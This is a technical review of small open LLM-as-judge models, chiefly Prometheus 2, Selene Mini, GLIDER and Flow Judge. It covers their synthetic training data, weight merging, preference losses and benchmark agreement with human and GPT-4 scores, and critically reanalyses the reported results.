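Prometheus 2 is an open trained judge that can score a single text or choose the better of two. Kim and colleagues released it in 2024, and developers of later open judges often use it as a baseline. The smaller of its two versions is built on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters. The larger is built on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which has about 47 billion. This version is too big to count as a small judge, but its results help show what a stronger base model adds.

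### The first Prometheus

In 2023, most open judges judged text by one general standard, such as helpfulness. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to serve as open judges that would apply any rubric a user wrote, such as whether an email was formal enough to send to a boss.

The resulting judge had learned only direct assessment. To choose between two texts, it scored each one separately with random sampling, repeating this until one score was higher. This always produces a winner, but when the judge rates two texts about equally, the winner depends largely on chance.

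The 13-billion-parameter version's main result was a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores on 45 texts, against 0.882 for GPT-4. With so few texts, the 95% confidence interval for 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the test can't show which judge agrees more closely with humans. GPT-4 had also written some of the texts to deserve a particular score, which probably made good and bad answers easier to tell apart than in ordinary output. On FLASK, a larger test with human scores, the same judge later reached only 0.449.

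### Training data that no person rated

Both generations of Prometheus were trained on the Feedback Collection, which Kim, Shin and colleagues produced almost entirely with GPT-4. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, each with a reference answer. For each instruction, it wrote five more answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, each with a critique. The collection therefore has 100,000 scored answers, 20,000 at each score. The prompt for these answers fixed their number of sentences so that the judge would not learn to reward length.

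This procedure sets the score before GPT-4 writes the text. For the bridge story, GPT-4 would receive a coherence rubric and a request for a summary that deserves a 2, with a critique explaining why. Nobody then rates the summary to check that it deserves a 2. The label therefore records the score GPT-4 was asked to write for, which is not quite the same as GPT-4's rating of the finished summary.

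Kim, Shin and colleagues built a test set, Feedback Bench, in the same way as the training data, with GPT-4 writing answers to match intended scores. When GPT-4 then judged these answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the intended ones, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus 13B. The researchers attribute Prometheus's advantage mainly to the similarity between the training and test data. It may have learned how GPT-4 writes when asked to be mediocre, and weak answers from other models may look different. When real chatbots wrote the answers and GPT-4 scored them in the usual way, the correlation between Prometheus 13B and GPT-4 was about 0.47 on each of three test sets. On those sets, two runs of GPT-4 had correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 with each other.

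For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues added the Preference Collection, a dataset that teaches pairwise ranking. Each of the 20,000 instructions has five answers, which form ten pairs, for a total of 200,000 pairs. The answer with the higher intended score counts as the better one. GPT-4 wrote a new critique for each pair. They gave it the verdict in the prompt but told it to compare the two answers first and name the winner only at the end, so the critique reads like reasoning toward a conclusion.

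Five annotators with a background in language processing read 200 of these critiques and found that 99.5% fitted the verdict and 98.5% addressed the criterion. In 88% of cases, they preferred the new critique to the two single-answer critiques joined together. They did not check whether the verdict itself was right, so nothing in the data would correct GPT-4's mistakes.

### How the merge works

The obvious way to teach a model two formats is joint training, in which the developer mixes both datasets and trains one model on the mixture. Kim and colleagues instead fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the Feedback Collection and another on the Preference Collection. They then combined the two copies weight by weight. In the simplest version, linear merging, this is a weighted average:

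θ_merged = α × θ_score + (1 − α) × θ_rank

Here θ stands for the full set of weights and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.300 in the base model, 0.304 in the scoring model and 0.298 in the ranking model, then with α at 0.5 it becomes 0.301 in the merged model. Merging repeats this calculation for all 7 billion weights and needs no further training. The merged model is the same size as the scoring model or the ranking model, so it takes no more compute to run than either one.

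Averaging the two models' weights can work because both models started from the same base and their weights changed only a little from it. Averaging the weights of unrelated models would normally produce nonsense.

Kim and colleagues settled on the DARE-Linear variant. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, short for "drop and rescale". DARE takes the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model's weights, sets a randomly chosen share p of them to zero, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.1, a change of 0.0040 has a 10% chance of becoming zero and otherwise grows to about 0.0044, so its average stays at 0.0040. DARE-Linear then adds the weighted changes from both models to the base weights.

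Yu and colleagues found that removing 90% of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights can have little effect on its performance. Removing them also leaves fewer places where one model's changes interfere with the other's.

The choice of DARE-Linear over linear merging hardly mattered. Across four scoring tests, the 7B model merged with DARE-Linear had an average correlation of 0.660, compared with 0.652 for the version merged linearly. Kim and colleagues list linear merging with α at 0.5 in their settings for the 7B model, but they describe using DARE-Linear in the text, and the published scores match the DARE-Linear results. They also chose the method on the same tests they used to report the final results, which slightly inflates those results.

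Task arithmetic, another merging method, averaged only 0.582. Its formula as printed simplifies to linear merging, so the lower score presumably comes from settings the formula leaves out.

### What merging improved

Kim and colleagues compared several ways of making the 7B judge. The scoring column below shows the average Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores on three tests: FLASK and two sets of chatbot answers, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench. The ranking column shows the average agreement with human choices on three sets of pairs.

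| Training | Scoring: correlation with GPT-4 | Ranking: agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 0.417 | 64.1% |
| Scoring data only | 0.539 | 64.8% |
| Ranking data only | – | 72.6% |
| Joint training on both | 0.485 | 73.1% |
| Two scoring models, merged | 0.517 | 64.1% |
| Two ranking models, merged | – | 72.2% |
| A scoring and a ranking model, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% |

Joint training made the judge worse at scoring than training on scores alone, so the two formats interfered with each other. Merging a scoring model with a ranking model avoided this and outperformed both approaches. To test whether averaging any two trained models would help by smoothing out their individual errors, Kim and colleagues merged two scoring models that differed only in their random starting point. The correlation fell to 0.517, below that of a single scoring model, so the benefit must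 come from combining the formats.

The Prometheus 2 paper also compares values of α, the scoring model's share in linear merging. Scoring was best when the two models had equal shares, and ranking was best with α at 0.3, which gives the ranking model more influence. The paper's best guess is that scoring and ranking are similar enough for the weights to combine but different enough to interfere during joint training, though it acknowledges that why merging works remains hard to explain.

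The merged 7B model's average of 0.624 may be too high. It includes a correlation of 0.659 on FLASK, but the main results give 0.617 for the same model and test. The figure of 0.659 is also the 8x7B model's result, so it may be a copying error. With 0.617, the average would be 0.610, and merging would still come first by a wide margin.

A more serious limitation is that the large gain is in agreement with GPT-4. Against human choices, the merged 7B judge beat the jointly trained one by less than half a percentage point on average. It did worse on one of the three sets, agreeing with people on 165 of 221 pairs, compared with 177 for joint training. Kim and colleagues don't report how the jointly trained judge's scores compare with human scores. The evidence that merging helps is stronger for the larger model, whose average agreement with human choices rose from 75.3% to 79.2%. It is still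 unclear whether merging brought the 7B judge closer to people or mainly closer to GPT-4.

### Agreement with people and with GPT-4

Of the four main scoring tests for Prometheus 2, only FLASK has human scores. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,740 instructions from 122 existing datasets and defined twelve skills that an answer might need, such as factuality, completeness and readability. GPT-4 selected the three most relevant skills for each instruction. Ten people from fields including computer science, economics and chemistry scored four chatbots' answers to 200 randomly chosen instructions, with three people scoring each item. The correlations below are with those human scores and with GPT-4's scores of the same answers.

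| Judge | With people | With GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.377 | 0.448 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.449 | 0.462 |
| Auto-J 13B | 0.473 | 0.430 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.659 |
| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | 0.573 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.679 | – |

Prometheus 2 7B clearly improves on Prometheus 13B, although it has about half as many parameters, and it comes close to Claude 3 Opus, a large proprietary model of the time. Its correlation with people is 0.10 higher than Prometheus 13B's, and its correlation with GPT-4 is 0.16 higher. Moving to the 8x7B model added another 0.04 with GPT-4 but only 0.01 with people.

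This does not prove that the judges merely copy GPT-4, because human scores are noisier than a model's, which lowers every figure in the middle column, and Claude 3 Opus also agrees more with GPT-4 than with people. But noise would lower all the judges' correlations in roughly the same proportion, and Auto-J, another open judge, agrees slightly more with people than with GPT-4. At least part of the progress therefore seems to be in matching GPT-4's scores specifically, so a developer who saw only the right-hand column would overestimate what the larger model adds.

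Kim and colleagues say that the 8x7B model halves the gap between GPT-4 and the best earlier open judge, which they identify as Prometheus 13B. But Auto-J scores higher than Prometheus 13B in their own results, at 0.473. With Auto-J as the baseline, the gap shrinks from 0.206 to 0.124, or by about 40%.

The human scorers in FLASK had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.488. If that is roughly the reliability of one scorer, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.74 for the average of three. A perfect judge's scores could then be expected to correlate with that average at about 0.86, the square root of 0.74. Prometheus 2 7B's correlation of 0.545 is a little under two thirds of that maximum, and GPT-4's is almost four fifths.

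These overall figures combine very different skills. The human scorers had an alpha of 0.730 on logical correctness, 0.296 on conciseness and 0.089 on readability, which is barely better than chance. When Ye and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, its correlations with the human scores followed the same pattern, at 0.896, 0.507 and 0.223. None of the twelve skills is called coherence, fluency or relevance. Readability is probably the nearest to the first two, and it is the skill on which the human scores are least reliable. The 0.545 for Prometheus 2 could come largely from checking answers for correctness against a reference answer, so it is weak evidence that the judge can assess prose.

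### Choosing between two texts

Three sets of answer pairs include human choices. HHH Alignment has 221 pairs that differ in helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty or some other respect. MT Bench Human Judgment has 3,360 pairs from chatbots, and Auto-J Eval has 1,392. The judges saw no reference answers. The figures leave out pairs that people called a tie, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT Bench | Auto-J Eval |
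|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 67.4% | 63.8% | 60.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, prompted | 77.4% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 85.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| PairRM 0.4B | 84.6% | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| Auto-J 13B | 75.6% | 69.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 91.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

Training raised the 7B model's agreement with people by 7 to 14 points, even though no person had picked the better response in any of its training pairs. It still trails GPT-4 by 8 to 16 points. On HHH Alignment, it also trails PairRM, a ranking model with less than a tenth of its parameters, by 10 points. However, PairRM had trained on data similar to HHH Alignment, and it did little better than guessing on the other two sets. Auto-J also did best on the set that resembles its training data, so a single test can overstate how well a model judges in general.

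The 8x7B model gained only half a point on MT Bench over its untrained base. Including ties also changes the results. Prometheus 2 can't output "tie" in a pairwise comparison, so Kim and colleagues scored the two answers separately and treated equal scores as a tie. On MT Bench, the 7B judge then agreed with people on 50.5% of pairs, less than the 53.8% for the prompted Mistral model.

Scoring each answer separately also shows whether the two formats lead to the same choices. On Auto-J Eval without ties, Prometheus 2 7B agreed with people on 75.1% of pairs when it compared the answers directly and 68.1% when it scored each alone. GPT-4's agreement fell further, from 83.1% to 54.3%. Kim and colleagues see the smaller drop as a sign of robustness. But much of GPT-4's drop may come from equal scores, which count as errors here, and a judge that gives two similar answers the same score is not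 necessarily inconsistent.

Repeatability improved less than agreement did. With random sampling, three runs of Prometheus 2 7B on FLASK had an alpha of 0.60 with one another, compared with 0.59 for the prompted Mistral model and 0.84 for GPT-4. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness, but Kim, Shin and colleagues found that judges then wrote less meaningful critiques. Averaging several runs is probably safer where single scores matter.

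### Without a reference answer, and other limits

The main scoring results for Prometheus 2 all come from prompts that include a reference answer. Developers often don't have one, since someone has to write one for every instruction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with human scores on FLASK and BiGGen Bench, leaving the reference answers out of the prompts. BiGGen Bench adds 2,840 human judgements, with a separate rubric for each item.

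| Judge | FLASK, with reference | FLASK, without | BiGGen, with reference | BiGGen, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.374 | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.403 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.599 | 0.554 |

Without a reference answer, the two trained judges' correlation with human scores on FLASK falls by 0.12 and 0.14, about twice as much as GPT-4's. Every example in the Feedback Collection included a reference answer, so the judges were trained to compare a text with a good one and had little training in assessing a text alone. They still do better than the prompted Mistral model, but a developer without references can expect a correlation with human scores of only about 0.4, and on FLASK the larger version has no advantage over the smaller under this condition.

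Removing references from the training data as well does not fix the problem. When Kim, Shin and colleagues did this with the first Prometheus 7B, its correlation with GPT-4 on Vicuna Bench fell from 0.457 to 0.349. Removing only the rubrics lowered it to 0.355, and removing only the critiques lowered it to 0.413.

Prometheus 2 is also less flexible than a general model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can only score answers from 1 to 5 or choose between two of them, whereas a proprietary model with a good prompt can also score from 1 to 10, rank five answers at once or use a checklist. They suggest that merging in another model for each new format might help, but did not test this. The Preference Collection is only in English. Kim and colleagues advise using the judge alongside human evaluation, not as a replacement for it.

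### M-Prometheus and the importance of the base model

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to other languages, with judges of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters built on Qwen2.5. They kept the original 1,000 rubrics and added examples in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write these examples because it was more fluent than GPT-4 outside English in early trials. Half of the new instructions had a reference answer, so that the judges would learn to work with and without one. They also added 80,000 examples to train the judges to score translations.

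On RewardBench, an English test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, Prometheus 2 7B was right 72.1% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a newer general model, did better without any training as a judge, at 78.2%. M-Prometheus 7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B after judge training, reached 76.8%, so the training made it slightly worse on this test. When Pombal and colleagues changed only the base model in their M-Prometheus recipe, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 70.8% with Mistral-7B to 77.7% with Qwen2.5-7B.

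Training helped far more on a specialised task, scoring translated passages from books without references. Qwen2.5-7B had a Kendall correlation of 0.18 with human rankings, and Prometheus 2 7B had 0.13. M-Prometheus 7B reached 0.44, above the 0.39 of GPT-4o, a large proprietary model. Most of this gain came from the translation examples, since a model trained with them but without the other multilingual data reached 0.42. Claude generated those examples too, so synthetic labels can improve a judge's agreement with people when the labels cover the task it is used for.

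The software that runs these judges is also called Prometheus, which can be misleading. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), a report on a language model for English and Hindi, uses the Prometheus-Eval framework to score qualities such as fluency and coherence, but with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge. In the FLASK comparison by Kim and colleagues, the scores from a 2023 version of that model had a correlation of 0.450 with human scores, about 0.1 lower than those from Prometheus 2 7B.

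## Selene Mini: training on good and bad evaluations of the same text

Atla, a London start-up, released Selene Mini, an open judge, in January 2025. It trained the judge on deliberately wrong evaluations as well as correct ones, whereas Kim and colleagues trained both halves of Prometheus 2 only on evaluations that counted as correct. According to its technical report, *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the company fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model with 8 billion parameters, on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets. In some examples the judge scores a text, and in others it chooses between two texts. The rest are classification tasks, in which the judge answers a question about a text with a label such as "yes" or "no".

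### One training example

In one example from the Feedback Collection, the dataset GPT-4 wrote for the first Prometheus, an author wants a funny note for a comic mystery novel. The response mentions that the author had reasons and inspirations but names none, and contains no jokes. Its score in the dataset is 1, on a rubric for how well the response uses humour.

To create a wrong evaluation, Atla picked a false score at random from those at least two points away from the true one. In this example, the options were 3, 4 and 5, and the pick was 3. Atla then prompted a language model to write a critique justifying each of the two scores. The critique for the true score lists blandness and a lack of anecdotes as faults, while the one for the false score includes praise for humour that isn't in the response. In ranking and yes-or-no tasks, the wrong evaluation supports the opposite verdict.

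The critique did not fit the score in 0.8% of the good evaluations and 23.7% of the bad ones, presumably because it is hard to argue for a wrong score. In the example above, the critique for the false score describes "a great job" of using humour, which sounds more like a 5 than a 3. Atla used a prompted model to find these mismatches and removed the good evaluations that had them, but not the bad ones. A mismatch probably does less harm in a bad evaluation, since training pushes the model away from it.

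The finished judge's critique and score disagreed in only about 0.1% of 3,000 evaluations. This shows that the two are consistent, but both can still be wrong, for example when the critique wrongly describes a text as funny and the score is too high.

Before generating the critiques, Atla also filtered four of its largest datasets with ArmoRM, a reward model (a model trained to score answers by quality). Atla dropped examples that scored below a threshold, which it set for each dataset by training trial judges. Filtering helped a lot for some datasets and little for others, compared with random samples of the same size.

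Neither filter directly tests whether the true score is correct. In the example, the true score is 1 because GPT-4 was instructed to write text that would earn a 1. Atla describes the labels in its pairwise datasets as human choices, so Selene Mini learned from both human and machine labels.

### The training loss

A training loss is a number that measures how far a model is from what the developer wants, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning, uses only the good evaluation:

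imitation loss = −log P(good) / length of the good evaluation

P(good) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole evaluation, given the prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both evaluations:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))])

P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls whenever the good evaluation becomes more likely relative to the bad one, so it can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the bad one's probability drops by a larger factor.

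Selene Mini's loss adds the two together, with a weight α that Atla set to 1:

total loss = DPO loss + α × imitation loss

Suppose both evaluations are 100 tokens long and have a log probability of −100 before training, and that β is 0.1. The table compares two possible results of training.

| | log P(good) | log P(bad) | DPO loss | Imitation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
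| Both become less likely | −110 | −150 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Only the bad one becomes less likely | −90 | −130 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The DPO loss is the same for both results, although the good evaluation has become about 22,000 times less likely in the first. The model would then put more probability on other text, which could be worse than either evaluation. The added term makes the total loss lower for the second result, so training favors that result. The term penalizes a fall in P(good) but does not rule one out.

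*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this version of the loss and tested it on school maths problems. The base model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, solved 55.6% of the problems. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions raised this to 65.2%, DPO alone to 61.8%, and one round with the combined loss to 73.1%.

They also tracked the probabilities during training. Imitation made the wrong solutions more likely along with the right ones, probably because the two share much of their wording. DPO alone made the right solutions less likely, as in the first result in the table.

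Results on maths problems may not carry over to evaluations, but some evidence suggests that imitation alone also falls short for judges. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report this in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* for SFR-Judge, a family of Salesforce judges that Wang and colleagues first described in September 2024. Atla does not compare its loss with plain imitation, so it is unclear how much of Selene Mini's performance comes from training on the wrong evaluations.

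SFR-Judge's 8-billion-parameter version has the same base model as Selene Mini and nearly the same loss, but the wrong evaluations in its training data are mistakes that a model actually made. Wang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model evaluate each text 20 times, and sorted the results by whether the verdict matched the label. Selene Mini's false scores are always at least two points off, so the DPO part of its loss never contrasts adjacent scores such as 3 and 4, which are probably harder to learn to tell apart.

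In 30% of Selene Mini's training examples and 15% of SFR-Judge's, there is a verdict but no critique. Wang and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in a long critique determine the verdict, so these short examples train the verdict more directly. In another 15% of SFR-Judge's examples, the model has to reconstruct a text from its evaluation.

### Results on 11 benchmarks

Atla tested Selene Mini on three scoring benchmarks, six ranking benchmarks and two classification benchmarks. The scoring figures below are Pearson correlations and the others are accuracies.

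| Benchmark | Task | Selene Mini | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | SFR-Judge 8B | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Scoring | 0.746 | 0.505 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.810 |
| FLASK | Scoring | 0.613 | 0.448 | 0.520 | 0.615 | 0.690 |
| BiGGen Bench | Scoring | 0.584 | 0.452 | 0.590 | 0.605 | 0.650 |
| RewardBench | Ranking | 0.891 | 0.750 | 0.887 | 0.801 | 0.846 |
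| LFQA | Ranking | 0.688 | 0.730 | 0.689 | 0.731 | 0.765 |
| HHH Alignment | Ranking | 0.900 | 0.882 | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.932 |
| EvalBiasBench | Ranking | 0.863 | 0.650 | 0.850 | 0.725 | 0.763 |
| InstruSum | Ranking | 0.732 | 0.608 | 0.749 | 0.701 | 0.769 |
| Auto-J Eval, with ties | Ranking | 0.576 | 0.506 | 0.603 | 0.625 | 0.513 |
| InfoBench | Classification | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.928 | 0.906 | 0.928 |
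| LLM-AggreFact | Classification | 0.778 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| Average of the three tasks | | 0.756 | 0.660 | 0.749 | 0.743 | 0.779 |

The comparison with the prompted Llama model best isolates the effect of training, because Atla ran both judges and they differ only in their training. Selene Mini's correlation with human scores is higher by 0.165 on FLASK and 0.132 on BiGGen Bench, so training brought the judge closer to people as well as to GPT-4. But on LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, accuracy fell from 0.730 to 0.688.

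Atla's main claim is that Selene Mini has a higher overall average than GPT-4o-mini, a cheap proprietary model from 2024, and every other small judge. GPT-4o-mini still leads on five of the 11 benchmarks, most clearly on Auto-J Eval, LFQA and BiGGen Bench, and only by a tiny margin on FLASK and LLM-AggreFact. Selene Mini's higher average comes mainly from RewardBench and EvalBiasBench. In each EvalBiasBench pair, the worse answer has some feature that tends to mislead judges, such as greater length. Without EvalBiasBench, Selene Mini's lead in the overall average would shrink from 0.013 to 0.006.

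EvalBiasBench is also small. The accuracies Wang and colleagues report for it are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests it has 80 pairs. The gap between Selene Mini and GPT-4o-mini would then be about 11 pairs. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, a judge from the researchers who made the benchmark, scores 0.875, slightly better than Selene Mini. Prometheus 2 7B scores 0.400, which is worse than guessing.

The lead over SFR-Judge 8B is even less secure. SFR-Judge is ahead on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and without FLASK it would also have the higher average, by about 0.001. Atla copied SFR-Judge's figures from Wang and colleagues instead of running the judge. The GPT-4o figures also match theirs, although Atla does not mark them as copied. On most ranking benchmarks, Wang and colleagues ran each judge twice, swapping the order of the two answers between runs, and reported the better run.

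Different teams can get considerably different results for the same judge. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.625 on EvalBiasBench in the tests by Wang and colleagues and 0.725 in Atla's, so an overall difference of 0.007 between two judges from different teams is too small to show which is better.

Prometheus 2 7B's average of 0.520, again from copied figures, exaggerates its weakness. It includes scores of 0.486 and 0.386 on the two classification benchmarks, a task the model was not designed to do. On scoring and ranking alone, its average is 0.56, compared with 0.58 for the prompted Llama model and 0.71 for Selene Mini. The copied FLASK correlation of 0.470 is also lower than the 0.545 that Kim and colleagues published for the same judge.

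### What the average measures

GPT-4 supplied the correct scores for MT-Bench, while people supplied those for FLASK and BiGGen Bench. Wang and colleagues describe the correct answers on the ranking and classification benchmarks as human annotations. Atla's claim that Selene Mini beats GPT-4o-mini on the scoring tasks depends on the GPT-4 scores. Selene Mini averages 0.648 and GPT-4o-mini 0.640, but that lead comes entirely from MT-Bench. On FLASK and BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o-mini agrees slightly more with the human scores.

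None of the 11 results is a separate score for coherence, fluency or relevance, so the overall average of 0.756 doesn't show how well Selene Mini judges any of them. Atla reports only the combined correlation for FLASK, not the one for readability. InstruSum contains summaries written to specific instructions, and its result is a single accuracy for choosing the better summary.

Only consistency has a fairly close counterpart, LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether a source supports a statement. Training raised accuracy on it by just 0.022, to about the level of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

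The average is also not a rate of agreement, because it combines correlations, where random scoring would give about 0, with accuracies, where guessing between two answers would give 0.5. It weights the three tasks equally, so each of the two classification benchmarks counts three times as much as each of the six ranking benchmarks.

### Tests against experts, and Judge Arena

Atla also compared Selene Mini with its base model on two expert-labelled datasets. CRAFT-MD contains conversations between a clinical language model and another model playing the patient. Medical experts answered three questions about each conversation. FinanceBench contains answers to questions about public companies, and the judge has to detect which answers include invented content.

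| Accuracy against expert labels | Selene Mini | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD: does the patient use medical terms? | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| CRAFT-MD: does the conversation cover the relevant medical history? | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CRAFT-MD: is it possible to reach a most likely diagnosis? | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| CRAFT-MD overall | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| FinanceBench | 0.717 | 0.664 |

The gains are useful evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar fields. Atla's release announcement, *Selene 1 Mini* (2025), makes the stronger claim that the results show high agreement with experts. That is hard to accept for the diagnosis question, which the judge got wrong 38% of the time. FinanceBench is balanced between answers with and without invented content, so guessing would score about 0.5. Atla gives no figures for GPT-4o-mini on either dataset. The announcement includes one medical conversation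 that GPT-4o-mini misjudged and Selene Mini judged correctly, but a single example chosen by the developer is very weak evidence.

Atla's report also cites Judge Arena, a website where visitors compare evaluations by two judges and vote for the better one. An early version of Selene Mini ranked first among 26 judges on 22 January 2025, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Atla developed the site itself and called the result preliminary. Because the ranking depends on visitors' preferences, a judge could also win votes with a persuasive critique even when its score is wrong.

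### GLIDER and Flow Judge

GLIDER and Flow Judge are about half the size of Selene Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters each, and both are based on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. In *GLIDER*, Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues (2024) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write texts covering 183 criteria and 685 subject areas, each with a right and a wrong evaluation. They trained GLIDER first by imitation and then with a preference loss similar to Selene Mini's. GLIDER also lists the phrases in the text that most affected its verdict. Removing these lists from the training data lowered GLIDER's correlation with human scores from 0.604 to 0.490 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.615 to 0.570 on FLASK.

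In these results, GLIDER matches Selene Mini on FLASK and scores slightly higher on BiGGen Bench, but the two teams' tests are not directly comparable. GPT-4o-mini's correlation on BiGGen Bench was 0.231 in the tests by Deshpande and colleagues and 0.605 in Atla's.

Flow Judge learned only by imitation, from a few thousand examples. According to Flow AI's *Flow Judge*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored the training texts, and the company discarded those with completely opposite scores. On new texts scored from 1 to 5, Flow Judge's scores had a correlation of 0.919 with the two models' labels. Deshpande and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.400 with human scores on FLASK. The two tests also used different texts and rubrics, so the change from model labels to human scores may not explain the whole gap.

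### What became of these judges

In April 2025, Atla announced a hosted version of Selene Mini and more than 30,000 downloads (*Selene Mini*, 2025). The company soon moved from general-purpose judges to software that finds failures in AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). Y Combinator, an investor in Atla, put total downloads of the Selene models at over 60,000 in its company profile (*Atla*), and has since listed Atla as inactive. People who downloaded Selene Mini's weights can still use them.

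Flow AI also tested a larger base model, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 (Vaahtio, 2025, *Phi-4 as an LLM Evaluator*), but Flow AI's *Flow-Judge-v0.1* still presents the original September 2024 version as the company's judge.

Researchers from Atla have since worked with much larger judges. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) prompted open models with 120 and 235 billion parameters to find errors in the work of AI agents, and asked three experienced data scientists to check the critiques. The annotators agreed with the best judge that there was an error at about 88% of the places it had flagged, but accepted its explanation at only about 65%. Even a strong judge can therefore reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and checking that its critique matches its score would not detect this.

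## Training on human ratings and by reinforcement learning

Prometheus 2 and Selene Mini learned from critiques by other language models. Two other training methods don't need such critiques. A developer can train a small model to predict human ratings of the kind of text it will judge. A developer can also use reinforcement learning, letting the model write its own reasoning and rewarding it when it reaches the correct verdict.

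### A very small judge trained on local ratings

Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to score answers to questions about the Singapore Prison Service. Their dataset has 97 human-written questions about passages from the service's website. Seven open models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters answered each question, producing 679 answers.

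Expert annotators scored each answer from −2 to 2 for completeness, clarity, interpretability, conciseness, accuracy and relevance. Wang and Lee kept both sets of scores for each answer instead of asking the annotators to agree on one. The criteria only partly match SummEval's. Clarity is close to fluency, and interpretability, which covers logic and organisation, is close to coherence. Relevance here means staying on topic, while missing information counts against completeness.

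The base model is Qwen3-1.7B. Storing each weight in 4 bits shrinks it to about 0.85 gigabytes. Training leaves these weights alone and adjusts a much smaller set of added ones. The prompt contains the passage, the question and the answer, and tells the model to output six numbers and nothing else. The loss covers only those numbers:

loss = −Σ log P(sₖ | prompt, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁), for k = 1 to 6

Here sₖ is the annotator's score on criterion k. The loss does not train the model to reproduce the prompt. It also treats all wrong scores alike, so if the annotator gave a 2, putting probability on 1 raises the loss as much as putting the same probability on −2.

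A model can easily memorise the wording of so few examples. Wang and Lee therefore augmented the data with altered copies of the examples, keeping the same scores. They reworded the instructions slightly, for example from "You will be given a context" to "You are given a context". They changed the order of the passage, question and answer so that the model could not rely on position. They also masked random inessential words in the prompt so that the model could not rely too much on any one of them.

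| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained with augmentation | 0.577 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained without augmentation | 0.430 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.246 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, prompted | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.196 |
| GPT-5-nano, prompted | 0.107 |
| GPT-5.2-chat, prompted with examples | 0.047 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with examples | 0.010 |

The trained judge leads the best GPT model by 0.33. Wang and Lee's abstract gives the lead as 0.23, which does not match their results.

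### How much of the lead is real

Wang and Lee augmented the data before splitting it into 90% for training and 10% for testing, so one copy of an answer could be in the training set and another, with the same scores, in the test set. They do not mention keeping copies together in either the main text or the appendix. In a random split, a test item with one other copy would have a 90% chance of that copy being in the training set, and an item with three other copies would have a 99.9% chance of at least one being there. The judge could then reproduce memorised scores without assessing the answer. The rise from 0.430 to 0.577 may come from better generalisation, but leaked copies would produce the same pattern.

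The result without augmentation, 0.430, is more reliable and still well above 0.246. It may also be affected by some leakage, because the training set could contain other answers to the same questions. The test set is also small, at about 68 answers before augmentation. Wang and Lee ran each trained judge only once because its output is deterministic, but retraining the same model with a different random seed could produce a different judge.

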